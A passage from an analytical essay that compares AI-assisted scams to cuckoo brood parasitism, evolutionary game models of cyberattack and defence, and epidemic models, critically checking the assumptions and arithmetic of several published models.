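Hosts can also evolve eggs that are harder to copy. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three small warblers in Zambia. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of two of them. One of these hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, lays eggs that differ greatly from one female to the next. The other, the red-faced cisticola, lays more uniform eggs but notices smaller differences. The researchers moved eggs between nests of the same species and recorded which ones the parents threw out. From the results, they estimated that the two species would reject real cuckoo finch eggs at almost the same rate, 49% for the prinia and 52% for the cisticola.

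The third species, the rattling cisticola, is intermediate in both respects. None of the 211 breeding records from the area shows a cuckoo finch egg in its nest. Spottiswoode and Stevens think it is probably a former host that won the arms race. This is a guess from one species, but two moderate defences could plausibly work well together. A similar defence against scams would be a sign of authenticity that differs for every pair or group of people, such as a word that only one family knows. Learning one family's word would not help a scammer deceive another family.

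How quickly new types appear affects whether the mix of types becomes stable. *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* (Liang, Yang and Takasu, 2017) models a host and a cuckoo that can each lay four types of egg. When about one egg-layer in 10,000 differs from her mother in colour or spotting, the types keep cycling. Hosts with a rare type do well and become common, then suffer as cuckoos with matching eggs spread. When the rate is above roughly one in 500, all four types settle at equal shares. AI gives scammers many new wordings, which by this logic would produce a constant mixture of scams instead of successive waves. But scammers have far more than four types to choose from, so the model is only a weak guide.

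Some parasites may punish resistance. Under the "mafia" hypothesis, a cuckoo returns to a nest that threw out her egg and destroys the rest of the clutch, which makes accepting the egg the host's better option. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) models these retaliators alongside "farmers", which destroy clutches only to make the host lay again. When rejecting an egg harms the host less than raising a cuckoo chick, the populations cycle. Retaliation leads hosts to accept, retaliators lose their advantage and become rare once acceptance is widespread, and hosts then go back to rejecting the first egg. When rejecting harms the host at least as much as raising the chick, hosts accept and retaliators disappear.

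The populations cycle around an unstable equilibrium. If retaliators lay only 75% as many eggs as farmers, half the hosts at that equilibrium accept the parasite's egg unconditionally. If they lay 96% as many, so that retaliating barely reduces egg-laying, 80% do. Biologists still argue over whether real cuckoos retaliate, although experiments with cowbirds, an American brood parasite, found that warblers that accepted the egg raised more young than those that rejected it. The reasoning about retaliation also applies to blackmail, where the criminal has to make threats credible, but it has little bearing on a fake delivery text, whose sender gains nothing by punishing someone who deleted it.

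In another group of models, the targets end up defenceless. Some orchids attract male wasps by imitating the scent of a female. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled a receiver that chooses how strict to be and a mimic that chooses how closely to imitate. Real and fake signals both vary, so a stricter receiver turns away more mimics but also more real mates. If being fooled does very little harm, strictness never evolves. If it does a lot of harm but imitation takes little effort, receivers first become stricter, then lose that strictness as the imitation approaches perfection, because excluding many fakes would then mean rejecting many real mates too.

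Suppose, for example, that signals follow the model's bell curves and a receiver accepts any signal within two standard deviations of the real average, which lets in 95% of real mates. A poor mimic, whose average lies three standard deviations away, gets through 16% of the time, and a good mimic at one standard deviation gets through 84% of the time. To cut the good mimic's success rate to 16%, the receiver would have to turn away about 74% of real mates.

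This is the most worrying result in the biological literature for cheap AI-written messages, but it depends on the receiver having only one signal to judge by. A parent who calls the old number is using a second signal, which the message's wording cannot affect. Lehtonen and Whitehead mention that real signals might evolve beyond what mimics can copy, but their model leaves this out.

Even in this model, mimicry disappears if it is a heavy burden on the mimic, being fooled does its target serious harm, and the mimic has good alternatives. If its alternatives are poor, the mimic settles on moderate imitation and its target on moderate strictness. Raising the costs of scamming should therefore drive out people with other options sooner than those without.

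### After the parasite has gone

In the cuckoo models, hosts lose their defences once cuckoos disappear, since rejecting eggs then has a downside and no benefit. Yang and colleagues tested this with the red-billed leiothrix, a songbird that cuckoos use as a host in Asia. People released it about a hundred years ago in Hawaii, which has no cuckoos. The researchers put a white model egg in each of 38 nests across China and Hawaii. The parents deserted two nests. In the rest, the birds rejected all 19 eggs in China and all 17 in Hawaii, nearly always within a day.

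A century without cuckoos had not visibly weakened the birds' rejection of foreign eggs, but the test used a plain white egg, which is easy to recognise, so it would have missed a loss of finer judgement. The eggs in Hawaii had changed. They differed less in colour between nests and more within a nest, and both changes would make a foreign egg harder to spot. So the egg colouring had decayed as a defence, while the rejection behaviour, which takes little to maintain, had survived.

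Learned defences can change much faster. After researchers trapped some cuckoos in 1989 at Nobeyama, another site in central Japan, cuckoos temporarily used a smaller share of magpie nests, and magpies rejected a smaller share of cuckoo eggs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine-Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, showed that rejection can also rise in individual birds. Grey bushchats in south-west China threw out a blue model egg in only 1 of 18 nests, but in 6 of 11 nests where they had already found and removed an obviously foreign white egg. The second group met the blue egg later in the breeding season, which the experiment did not control for, so the timing may explain some of the difference.

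Human suspicion is learned, so it is more like the bushchat's defence than the leiothrix's. If scams became rare, people would probably stop checking, but a filter rule would stay in force until an engineer removed it.

### Testing the analogy

Cuckoos and scammers differ in at least four ways, and each affects the likely outcome.

Scammers learn in days, whereas the look of a cuckoo's eggs is inherited and changes only over generations. In the minimal model, however, the equilibrium does not depend on speed. If both sides reacted a hundred times faster, the 45-year swing would take about five months but would still centre on the same level of attack. Faster learning on both sides therefore makes a stable equilibrium bumpier, but it makes neither runaway harm nor collective immunity more likely. If only the attackers speed up, harm can stay near its undefended level until defenders respond,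 so large temporary surges become more likely.

Scammers can also change targets at will, which cuckoos do only slowly. Takasu's generalist model shows what happens when a parasite uses several host species, each of which begins to gain from defence at a different level of attack. At equilibrium, species that gain from defence at low levels of attack always reject the parasite's eggs, and species that gain only at high levels always accept them. At most one species in between has both rejecters and accepters. This resembles the brown-headed cowbird's many host species, most of which either nearly always accept its eggs or nearly always reject them.

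The parasites never run short of hosts, because the species that accept parasitism keep them numerous. The well-defended species then have to keep up their defences permanently, because attacks stay at a level that those defences would otherwise have reduced. Takasu's parasites also choose hosts without preference, whereas scammers can seek out undefended people, which would make things worse for those people. Free switching between hosts thus makes collective immunity less likely and a stable equilibrium more likely, with the harm concentrated on people who find it hardest to be careful, for instance because their job requires them to answer strangers. Harm can also keep growing for longer, as attackers move to new groups when the old ones learn.

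Host birds can evolve defenses without learning, because a bird that accepts every cuckoo egg leaves few descendants and the trait becomes rarer. Scam victims lose money instead of offspring, so they become harder to fool only by learning. They are also still there the next year, usually with new income. In the model, a shrinking host population limits the parasites. Scams lack this limit, so they can support attackers for longer than a host that never defends itself could support cuckoos.

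The losses are also small for most people. "Hi mum" scams take an estimated £2.3 million a year at least, or about 4 pence per British adult, which at £12 an hour is worth roughly twelve seconds of attention. Habits such as ringing back are worth more than this because they also protect against other scams. Still, if each person weighs only their own expected loss, many will sensibly do little, like the hosts that face a 20% cost of rejection. Individual caution is therefore unlikely to produce collective immunity. Lasting runaway harm is also unlikely, because each rise in losses makes defence worthwhile for more people, and for the banks that see the losses of all their customers together.

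Finally, many defenders can adopt a defence at once. In the cuckoo model, each pair decides for itself, and rejection stops spreading when it no longer benefits the individual pair. An email provider can protect every customer and keep the protection in place after attacks fall. The share of people protected can then pass the point at which attacks become unprofitable, so collective immunity is possible even when defence has drawbacks. The provider has to accept those drawbacks, mainly genuine messages that customers never see, and enough other providers have to do the same, since scammers will move to the ones that don't.

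The drawback of sharing a filter is that a scam that gets past it for one customer gets past it for everyone with the same provider. Prinias avoid this problem because their eggs differ from nest to nest. In the Braunschweig phishing experiment, the university's filter missed nearly all the AI-personalised messages. Until somebody reports such a campaign, thousands of people have the same gap in their defences, which makes sudden large surges more likely than among hosts that each defend themselves differently.

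## Game models of attackers and defenders

The replicator rule in the minimal cuckoo model comes from evolutionary game theory, which predicts where a population ends up when its members copy whoever earns more. The theory applies when a player's earnings depend on what other players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio. When females outnumber males, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who tend to have sons have more grandchildren and males become more common. The advantage reverses when males are in the majority, so the population settles at equal numbers.

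Classical game theory studies what a rational player would choose, while evolutionary game theory studies whole populations whose members keep a strategy until they copy someone else's (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*). In one simple copying rule, a player occasionally compares earnings with a randomly chosen other player. If the other earns more, the player switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this rule produces the replicator dynamics without requiring players to plan ahead or understand the game.

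### Who gives up, and when

Adeela Bashir of Teesside University and her co-authors have built three such models of cyberattacks in general, of which phishing is one kind. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, May 2026) starts with 100 attackers, who can attack or abstain, and 100 defenders, who can defend or not. An attack costs *c_a* and brings the attacker *b_a* if it succeeds. Defending costs *c_d* and stops an attack with probability *p_d*. A defender loses *w* if an attack succeeds and gains *b_d* if not breached.

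| | Defender earns | Attacker earns |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 0 | 0 |
| No defence, attack | −*w* | *b_a* − *c_a* |
| Defence, no attack | *b_d* − *c_d* | 0 |
| Defence, attack | *p_d* × *b_d* − (1 − *p_d*) × *w* − *c_d* | *b_a* × (1 − *p_d*) − *c_a* |

Comparing the rows shows four conditions under which one side gives up. The last column uses the paper's baseline values of *b_a* = 0.90, *c_a* = 0.41, *b_d* = 0.79, *c_d* = 0.20, *w* = 0.98 and *p_d* = 0.26.

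| Who gives up | Condition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers facing defenders | *c_a* > *b_a* × (1 − *p_d*) | 0.41 against 0.67: they keep attacking |
| Attackers facing undefended targets | *c_a* > *b_a* | 0.41 against 0.90: they keep attacking |
| Defenders under attack | *c_d* > *p_d* × (*b_d* + *w*) | 0.20 against 0.46: they keep defending |
| Defenders not under attack | *c_d* > *b_d* | 0.20 against 0.79: they keep defending |

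With these values, everybody attacks and everybody defends. Attacking becomes unprofitable only if defence works more than 1 − 0.41/0.90, or about 54%, of the time. This is the break-even threshold *p*\* written in other symbols. If AI cut the cost of an attack to 0.01 and nothing else changed, defence would have to work about 99% of the time to make attacking unprofitable.

The second and fourth conditions can never hold, because the model requires *c_a* to be below *b_a* and *c_d* to be below *b_d*. Undefended targets therefore always attract attackers, and defenders always keep defending even when nobody attacks them. The assumption that *c_d* is below *b_d* becomes important later.

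Chance also affects the outcome in a population of 100. When every target defends, an attacker earns 0.26 more than an abstainer, but in the paper's weak-copying setting, an abstainer who compares himself with an attacker copies him only 50.6% of the time. A lone attacker among 99 abstainers ends up converting them all 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% by chance alone. A lone abstainer among 99 attackers converts them all 0.2% of the time. The model's results are therefore shares of time spent in each state, and a population can spend some of its time in unprofitable states.

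Bashir and colleagues varied one value at a time. Attacks died out once defence worked more than about 55% of the time, as the first condition predicts, and they also faded when attacking became expensive or the prize shrank. They conclude that the state where everyone defends and nobody attacks dominates when *p_d*, *w* and *b_d* are fairly high, *c_d* is below 0.3, the cost of an attack, *c_a*, is above 0.4, and the prize, *b_a*, is below 0.6. An attack then costs at least two-thirds of the prize. The invented scammer, who pays 3 cents to reach someone worth 50 cents on average, spends 6% of the prize.

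They also report that attacks stop when defence is cheap enough or the asset is valuable enough. This is hard to reconcile with their first condition, which includes neither the cost of defence nor the value of the asset. At the baseline *p_d* of 0.26, an attacker profits from defended targets no matter how little the defence costs.

### Committed defenders and subsidies

The same paper then has every target choose between strong and weak defence. Strong defence stops 82% of attacks and costs 0.41, while weak defence stops 75% and costs 0.20. Attacking a strong defender costs 0.85, and attacking a weak one costs 0.10. From the paper's formulas, attackers lose 0.51 per attack on strong defenders and gain 0.30 on weak ones. Weak defence earns the defender slightly more, by 0.022 under attack and 0.01 otherwise. When players respond strongly to what others earn, defenders move towards weak defence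 and attacks continue.

The researchers add a few committed defenders, such as government agencies or security companies, who always choose strong defence and never copy anyone. Strong defence therefore never disappears, and ordinary defenders always have examples to copy. Three committed defenders in 100 are enough to make strong defence widespread if copying depends only loosely on earnings. If copying depends strongly on earnings, weak defence becomes the norm again, and only near-universal commitment reliably ends the attacks.

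If a subsidy covers the committed defenders' costs, however, about six of them are enough to get ordinary defenders to switch to strong defence. Ordinary defenders look at what strong defenders earn on average, including the subsidised ones. Six subsidies of 0.41, spread over 100 defenders, raise that average by 0.025, just more than the 0.022 by which strong defence trails weak defence. If the gap had been 0.10, it would have taken 25 subsidised defenders. The ordinary defenders who switch still pay the full cost and would be slightly better off with weak defence, so the mechanism relies on their not noticing this.

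Bashir and colleagues tested how much the result depended on these values by drawing 10,000 random games and keeping those in which strong defenders are the less profitable targets.

| Long-run frequency | Attack attempts | Strong defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No committed defenders | 0.393 | 0.583 | 0.134 |
| Six committed | 0.375 | 0.806 | 0.108 |
| Six committed and subsidised | 0.360 | 0.998 | 0.088 |
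| All 100 committed | 0.362 | 1.000 | 0.091 |

The subsidy cuts successful attacks by about a third but attempts by only 8%. Defenders are better protected, but they don't gain collective immunity, since anyone left unprotected would face almost as many attacks as before. Results also vary widely between games, with the standard deviation of successful attacks about as large as the average in every row.

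Subsidies raise the defenders' average earnings from 0.274 to 0.315 when ten defenders are committed. This gain of 0.041 is just the subsidy, ten payments of 0.41 shared among 100 defenders, and the calculation leaves out the cost to taxpayers. The subsidy result also depends on strong defence making an attack 8.5 times as expensive. If AI cut the cost of attacking strong defenders to 0.10, the same as for weak ones, attackers would gain 0.24 per attack even if every defender had strong defence.

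### Five resting points

Their earlier model, from Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, uses the same payoffs but very large populations, so chance drops out. Let *x* be the share of attackers who attack and *y* the share of defenders who defend. Leaving out fines, the replicator equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × [*b_a* × (1 − *p_d* × *y*) − *c_a*]

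d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*) × [*b_d* − *c_d* + *x* × (*p_d* × *w* − (1 − *p_d*) × *b_d*)]

The first bracket is what an attacker gains by attacking instead of abstaining, and the second is what a defender gains by defending. The shares stop changing at five points. At four of them each side is unanimous, and the fifth is a mixture. Which of the four corners are stable follows from the four conditions above. (The paper's text misprints one of them with 1 + *p_d* in place of 1 − *p_d*, but its table of eigenvalues has it right.)

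The researchers drew 100,000 random games. The most common stable outcome, in 39.8% of them, was that everyone defends and everyone attacks. Defence without attacks came next, followed by attacks without defence. The model assumes that defending is worthwhile even when there are no attacks, so no game could settle on neither defence nor attacks. The researchers nevertheless read the absence of that outcome as a warning against running an unprotected system. The 39.8% depends on the ranges from which they drew the games' parameters, so it is not an estimate of how likely the outcome is in the real world.

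In 1.6% of the games, two outcomes were stable, and which one a population reached depended on its history. Suppose an attack costs 0.4 and brings 0.5 if it succeeds, defending costs 0.4 and works 30% of the time, and *b_d* and *w* are both 0.5. If everyone defends, an attack brings only 0.35 on average, less than it costs, so attackers stay away. Defending is still worthwhile because *b_d* exceeds its cost. If nobody defends, attackers profit, and nobody starts defending because it would cost 0.4 and gain only 0.3. A society where nobody defends could escape only if many people began defending together.

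The 2025 paper also tests fines. An expected fine of 0.1 per attack, meaning the chance of being caught times the penalty, was enough to make defence without attacks the most common outcome. If the chance of being caught were 0.05%, roughly the estimate for romance-baiting criminals over a whole career, the penalty would have to be 200 times the largest loss the model allows. The result is also in tension with the May 2026 paper, which concludes that subsidising defenders works better than penalising attackers but doesn't include penalties in its model.

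Of the three papers, only the 2025 one uses real data, a public dataset on attacks against organisations from 2014 to 2020. Smaller organisations reported more attacks than larger ones, and organisations with better prevention, detection and recovery suffered fewer successful attacks. Both trends fit the model, but they would fit almost any model in which defence helps. The researchers compared only the direction of the trends with the model and did not use the data to estimate what attacks cost or how often defence works.

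### Neighbours on a grid

In the third model, which Bashir and colleagues published in July 2026, defence wins far more often when agents deal only with their neighbours on a grid. Each agent plays both attacker and defender in every encounter and earns the average of the two payoffs. Neighbouring attackers damage one another, so they do worse than neighbours who defend and never attack. In one of the paper's settings, with an attack cost of 0.4, two neighbours who defend without attacking each earn 0.25, while two who attack without defending each lose 0.35. Attackers at the edge of a cluster of peaceful defenders therefore copy them, and the cluster grows. Scammers would not face this pressure, because their victims do not attack them back.

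The grid and the freely mixing population also differ in more than how agents mix. The freely mixing population has 100 agents and the grid has 10,000, so chance blurs the results far more in the freely mixing one. Agents on the grid also compare earnings summed over four neighbours, which makes them respond more strongly to differences in earnings. These two choices probably explain some of the contrast between blurred coexistence and sharp victory. The payoff matrix printed in the paper also gives an agent the same earnings whether or not it defends itself, which contradicts the paper's formula. If the simulations used this matrix, they would need to be rerun.

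### If defending pays only under attack

In all three models, a defended target that nobody attacks earns *b_d* − *c_d*, and an undefended one earns nothing. But *b_d* is meant to represent the benefit of not being breached, and neither target has been breached. If both receive *b_d*, only the fourth condition changes, so that defenders who are not under attack stop defending whenever *c_d* is positive.

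At the baseline this makes no difference, because attackers never leave. But suppose defence works 70% of the time and the other values stay the same. In the published version, everyone defends, the attackers give up and the story ends there. In the corrected version it goes on:

1. Everyone defends. An attack costs 0.41 and brings 0.27 on average, so the attackers stop.
2. Nobody attacks. Defending costs 0.20 and gains nothing, so people let their defences lapse.
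3. Nobody defends. An attack now brings 0.90, so the attackers return.
4. Everyone is under attack. Defending costs 0.20 and is worth 1.24, so people take it up again.

The two populations cycle around a point where 16% of attackers attack and 78% of defenders defend. As in the cuckoo model, the cost of defending sets the share of attackers who attack at that point, which here is *c_d* / (*p_d* × (*b_d* + *w*)). Halving that cost would halve the share to 8%.

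Cheap attacks would end this cycle, with everyone attacking and everyone defending permanently. At an attack cost of 0.01, a defence that blocks 70% of attacks no longer deters anyone, and the remaining 30% succeed.

Criminologists know this structure as the inspection game, in which police decide whether to inspect and citizens decide whether to break the law, and inspecting is worthwhile only if there is crime to find. Andreozzi (2002) applied replicator dynamics to the game and found that enforcement and offending are likely to oscillate, with offending averaging its equilibrium level. Counterintuitively, the game implies that heavier penalties reduce inspection and leave crime unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this in laboratory experiments and concluded that punishment does deter crime,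 because people do not reason as far ahead as the theory assumes. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that the paradox disappears when the populations are finite.

The cycle can also occur when players interact only with their neighbours. Perc, Donnay and Helbing (2013), in *Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior*, put criminals, inspectors and ordinary people on a grid much like the one in the July 2026 model. Inspecting lowers an inspector's payoff whether or not it finds any crime. Criminals do better than ordinary people, inspectors do better than criminals, and ordinary people do better than inspectors because they don't lose payoff by inspecting. When the temptation to commit crime and the payoff lost by inspecting are both fairly low, the three groups keep replacing one another across the grid and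 crime keeps coming back.

The benefit of defending when no one attacks probably explains much of the difference between the two grids. In the 2026 setting above, peaceful neighbours earn 0.25 each by defending and nothing if they stop. If both received *b_d*, an agent deep inside a defended cluster would earn 0.15 more by dropping its defence, and the cluster would shrink from the inside.

In the related model of *A double-edged sword*, raising the reward for punishing criminals can help the ordinary people who leave the punishing to others. Subsidies for defenders may also call for caution, since they could likewise make it safer for everyone else to stop defending.

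### Keeping defence up in quiet times

Some defences bring benefits even when there are no attacks. A spam filter also removes unwanted adverts, a password manager saves typing, and an insurer may charge a protected company less. In the example with 70% defence, a side benefit worth 0.10 when there are no attacks, half the cost of defending, would lower the attack level at the centre of the cycle from 16% to 9%. If the benefit exceeded the full cost of 0.20, defence would stay in place and attacks would not return. Personal suspicion has few side benefits, so it is the defence most likely to lapse.

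Public pressure can have the same effect. In *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices*, d'Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2012) study parents who decide whether to vaccinate their children. If parents only copy one another, uptake tends to fall when the disease becomes rare, and the disease comes back. They then add public health messages whose effect does not depend on how much disease is around. With weak messaging, swings can still occur. Stronger messaging eliminates the disease, and very strong messaging leads everyone to vaccinate.

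They use Italian measles vaccination as an example. Uptake was 56% in 1996 and reached 90% in 2008, after the authorities made the vaccine free and ran national campaigns. Several things changed at once and there were too few data to fit the model properly, so the example supports the mechanism only loosely. For scams, the equivalent would be a rule requiring banks and phone companies to keep up their checks even in years with few scams.

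The prediction of endless cycles is fragile. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, shows that when each side has two strategies, the replicator dynamics either circle the mixed point forever or move away from it towards a corner. The 2025 model can only move towards a corner, because its assumption about quiet times rules out cycles. But small changes to the copying rule can make the swings die out or grow. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that they die out if each player observes two or more others before switching, rather than just one. Real people hear about scams from many others, so damped swings around a steady level seem more plausible than perpetual ones.

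### Invented numbers and missing filters

Nobody has measured the values in these models for scams. They are unitless numbers, mostly between 0 and 1, that the researchers chose or drew at random. The direction of an effect can still be informative. For instance, a lower attack cost always raises the level of defence needed to deter attackers. But the exact thresholds, such as six subsidised defenders in 100, are not a reliable basis for setting budgets.

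The structure of these models also limits the outcomes they can produce. The number of attackers is fixed, an encounter is a single attack, and a defender can lose no more than *w*, so no parameter values can produce runaway harm. The models can only help distinguish a stable equilibrium from collective immunity. None of the three models includes the main effect of AI, which is to let one attacker reach many more people.

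Attackers in these models also never get better at attacking, a limitation that Bashir and colleagues acknowledge in the May 2026 paper. The scambaiting game by Satyam and colleagues lets both sides improve, but it covers only one kind of defence, decoys that imitate victims. In its simulations, decoys gained more from imitating victims better than scammers gained from getting better at spotting decoys.

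Like the cuckoo models, these models have no email provider that defends everyone at once. With 70% defence and a benefit *b_d* that goes to everyone who avoids a breach, people deciding individually get an average payoff of about 0.50 at the centre of the cycle. If a provider kept defending everyone, the attackers would stay away and each person would get 0.59. The provider would have a reason to continue while the attackers stayed away, because it would bear the consequences of their return.

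Committed defenders in the May 2026 model come closest to such a provider, but each protects only itself and helps the others by setting an example. A provider with 78 of the 100 targets as customers could deter attackers without defenders copying one another, as long as attackers could not tell its customers from the other targets. This works only while an attack costs 0.41. At a cost of 0.01, attacks would still be profitable even if the provider's 70% filter covered all 100 targets.

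## Epidemic models and herd immunity

Unlike the game models, epidemic models allow runaway growth in harm, because each case causes further cases. The idea of collective immunity also comes from epidemic models, where it is called herd immunity. How well these models apply to scams depends on whether one successful scam leads to others.

### How an epidemic grows and stops

The standard model divides a population into susceptible people (*S*), infected people (*I*) and recovered people who are now immune (*R*). If the letters stand for shares of the population, the equations are

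d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible, and an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, the average number of people one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population.

Suppose R0 is 5 and people stay infectious for a week. Cases at first double about every 29 hours. If a share *p* of the population is already immune, each case causes only 5 × (1 − *p*) new ones, and this drops below one when *p* exceeds

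1 − 1/R0 = 1 − 1/5 = 80%

The herd immunity threshold in this model is 80%. If that share of people are vaccinated beforehand, an outbreak dies out and the other 20% are mostly safe too. If the disease spreads unchecked instead, so many people are infected when immunity reaches 80% that they go on to infect nearly all the rest, and 99.3% of people eventually catch the disease.

### When immunity wears off

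Now let recovered people lose their immunity at a rate ω and become susceptible again. The infection no longer burns out. When cases are rare, more people lose immunity than gain it, so the susceptible share rises until each case again causes more than one new case. When cases are common, the reverse happens. The swings die down, and the population settles at the point where each case causes exactly one more. At that point the susceptible share is 1/R0, and the infected share is

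*I* = (1 − 1/R0) × ω / (γ + ω)

With the same R0 of 5, a week of infection and a year of immunity, about 1.5% of the population is infected at any time, and the average person catches the disease every 15 months. *Extending susceptible-infectious-recovered-susceptible epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* (El Khalifi and Britton, 2023) gives 1.6% for the same case. Shorter immunity raises the steady level, as *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* shows with simulated epidemics.

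Herd immunity is still possible, but only with continual vaccination. In this example, El Khalifi and Britton calculate that a population of 10 million would need 8.1 million vaccinations a year if each person loses all immunity in one step. If immunity fades gradually, the steady level of infection is higher, and the population would need 12.5 million doses a year for a linear decline or 21.4 million for an exponential one. It needs more doses because people must get a booster before their immunity falls below about 60%, so each dose adds less than half of full immunity.

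Many diseases persist for two reasons. Immunity fades, and, as *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation* explains, new variants evolve against which old immunity works less well. Influenza persists for both reasons, and it keeps circulating even if everybody has been vaccinated or infected before. Similarly, people forget warnings about scams, and scammers invent new tricks. If a warning kept someone careful for only three months, keeping 80% of people careful would take 3.2 effective warnings per person per year. This part of epidemic theory therefore suggests a stable equilibrium, at a level that depends on how long protection lasts.

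### An epidemic model of scammers and victims

Tijani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle*, built an epidemic model specifically for scams. It has five groups: susceptible people (*S*), victims (*V*), recovered victims who are resistant for a while (*R*), active scammers (*A*) and removed scammers (*Q*). The equations are

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SA* + σ*R*

d*V*/d*t* = β*SA* − γ*V* − ψ*V*

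d*R*/d*t* = γ*V* − σ*R*

d*A*/d*t* = δ*A* − μ*A* − λ*A* + ψ*V*

d*Q*/d*t* = λ*A*

Some of the Greek letters have new meanings here. The table gives them, along with the values that the researchers obtained by fitting the model to monthly fraud reports from each Canadian province between January 2021 and March 2025. The reports came from the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre. The reproduction number is

R0 = β × ψ × *N* / ((γ + ψ) × (μ + λ − δ))

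where *N* is the size of the population. The last column shows by what percentage R0 changes when a rate rises by 1%.

| Rate | Meaning | Fitted value | Effect on R0 of a 1% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Scammers turn susceptible people into victims | 0.008425 | +1.00% |
| γ | Victims recover and become resistant | 0.059366 | −1.00% |
| σ | Resistant people become susceptible again | 0.023868 | none |
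| ψ | Victims become scammers | 0.000004 | +1.00% |
| δ | Scammers recruit new scammers | 0.026109 | +4.03% |
| μ | Scammers quit | 0.016590 | −2.56% |
| λ | Police catch scammers | 0.016003 | −2.47% |

The three rates that describe scammers' careers have the largest effects. Tijani and colleagues conclude that the spread of scams depends mainly on how scammers join and leave, and much less on how easily people fall for them. They prioritise cutting off recruitment and removing scammers over measures aimed at victims, although they also favour teaching victims to avoid the next scam.

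### Checking the conclusion

The numbers in the last column are large because scammers join almost as fast as they leave. The effect of recruitment is δ / (μ + λ − δ), and at the fitted values the denominator is only 0.0065. When the rates are this close to balancing, R0 is very sensitive to all three.

The Canadian data cannot confirm that the balance is this close. The researchers fitted the model to numbers of victims, and the three rates affect those numbers only through the combination μ + λ − δ. If we cut the arrest rate from 0.016 to zero and lower the recruitment rate by the same amount, the model predicts exactly the same number of victims every month, so it fits the reports equally well. But the effect of arrests on R0 is now zero instead of −2.47, and the effect of recruitment falls from +4.03 to +1.56. The split between arrests, quitting and recruitment therefore comes from the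 ranges the researchers allowed, not from the fraud reports.

The fitted split is also implausible. It implies that police catch 49% of scammers who leave the business, whereas Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate below 0.05% for romance-baiting. The paper's claim that quitting reduces scams more than arrest does has no basis, because both rates multiply the number of active scammers in the same equation, so an equal increase in either has an equal effect.

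A deeper problem is the term δ*A*, which adds new scammers in proportion to the number of existing ones, whether or not anyone is making money. Recruitment would continue as before even if everyone in Canada became impossible to fool. Victims can add to the number of scammers only by becoming scammers themselves, and at the fitted rates about one in 15,000 does. The finding that victims matter little is therefore close to an assumption of the model.

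A small change shows how much depends on this. Suppose recruitment depends on takings, so that each successful scam attracts *e* new scammers on average, and ignore the few victims who switch sides. The equation for active scammers becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *e*β*SA* − (μ + λ)*A*

and R0 is *e* × β × *N* / (μ + λ). Making people 1% harder to fool now lowers R0 by 1%, while a 1% rise in the arrest rate lowers it by about 0.5%. The ranking has reversed. This version is invented and nobody has fitted it to data, but it seems closer to how scams work, since scammers who earn nothing tend to stop.

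R0 also depends on the population size, *N*, and the paper gives no figure for either. At the fitted rates, R0 passes 1 when *N* is about 11,400. The scammers die out in most of the paper's simulations, which suggests a small *N*. For Canada's roughly 40 million people, R0 would be about 3,500, and ending recruitment altogether would reduce it only to about 700. But the fitted β cannot really apply to a population that large, because each scammer would then claim over 300,000 victims a day.

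Tijani and colleagues also state that scams settle at a stable level whenever R0 is above 1. This cannot be right as written, because the number of removed scammers keeps growing as long as any scammers are active, so the five equations cannot reach an equilibrium while scams continue. In the paper's own algebra, such an equilibrium exists only when R0 is exactly 1. Leaving out the removed scammers does not solve the problem, because ψ*V* victims a day become scammers and nobody replaces them, so the combined number of susceptible people, victims and recovered victims keeps falling. At the fitted rate, that number would take more than a thousand years to halve, so a plateau could look like an equilibrium for any practical purpose.

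The paper's second sensitivity analysis varies all the rates at once and counts the total burden of victims over about four years. Recruitment and quitting have no detectable effect on this total, and arrests have very little. This weakens the paper's main conclusion for readers who care mainly about victims. But the evidence is also weak, because the analysis allows the rate at which victims become scammers to reach 25,000 times its fitted value, which hides the effects of the other rates.

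A few of the paper's findings hold up. Scammers disappear sooner if fewer join or more leave, which would be true in almost any model. Helping victims recover faster reduces the number of people who are victims at any one time. Victims who become scammers can sustain a scam that would otherwise die out. This could matter where gangs lure people with fake job offers and then force them to deceive others, but the fit to Canadian data gives no sign that it matters in Canada. The paper's main result, the comparison between removing scammers and protecting victims, does not hold up.

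### Transmitted and broadcast attacks

Herd immunity in the strict sense requires infection to pass from one victim to another. Some attacks work this way. Action Fraud, the British reporting centre for fraud, describes "on-platform chain hacking", in which a fraudster takes over someone's account and poses as its owner to deceive other people. Some malicious software also spreads this way. The ILOVEYOU worm arrived as an email and, when opened, sent itself to everyone in the recipient's address book.

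Most scams do not spread from victim to victim. A "Hi mum" text comes from a SIM box, and a parent who pays does not pass the scam on to anyone. We can call attacks that spread through their victims transmitted and attacks like the "Hi mum" text broadcast. New victims appear at the rate β*SI* for a transmitted attack and β*S* for a broadcast one, so the equations differ only by the factor *I*, the number of existing victims.

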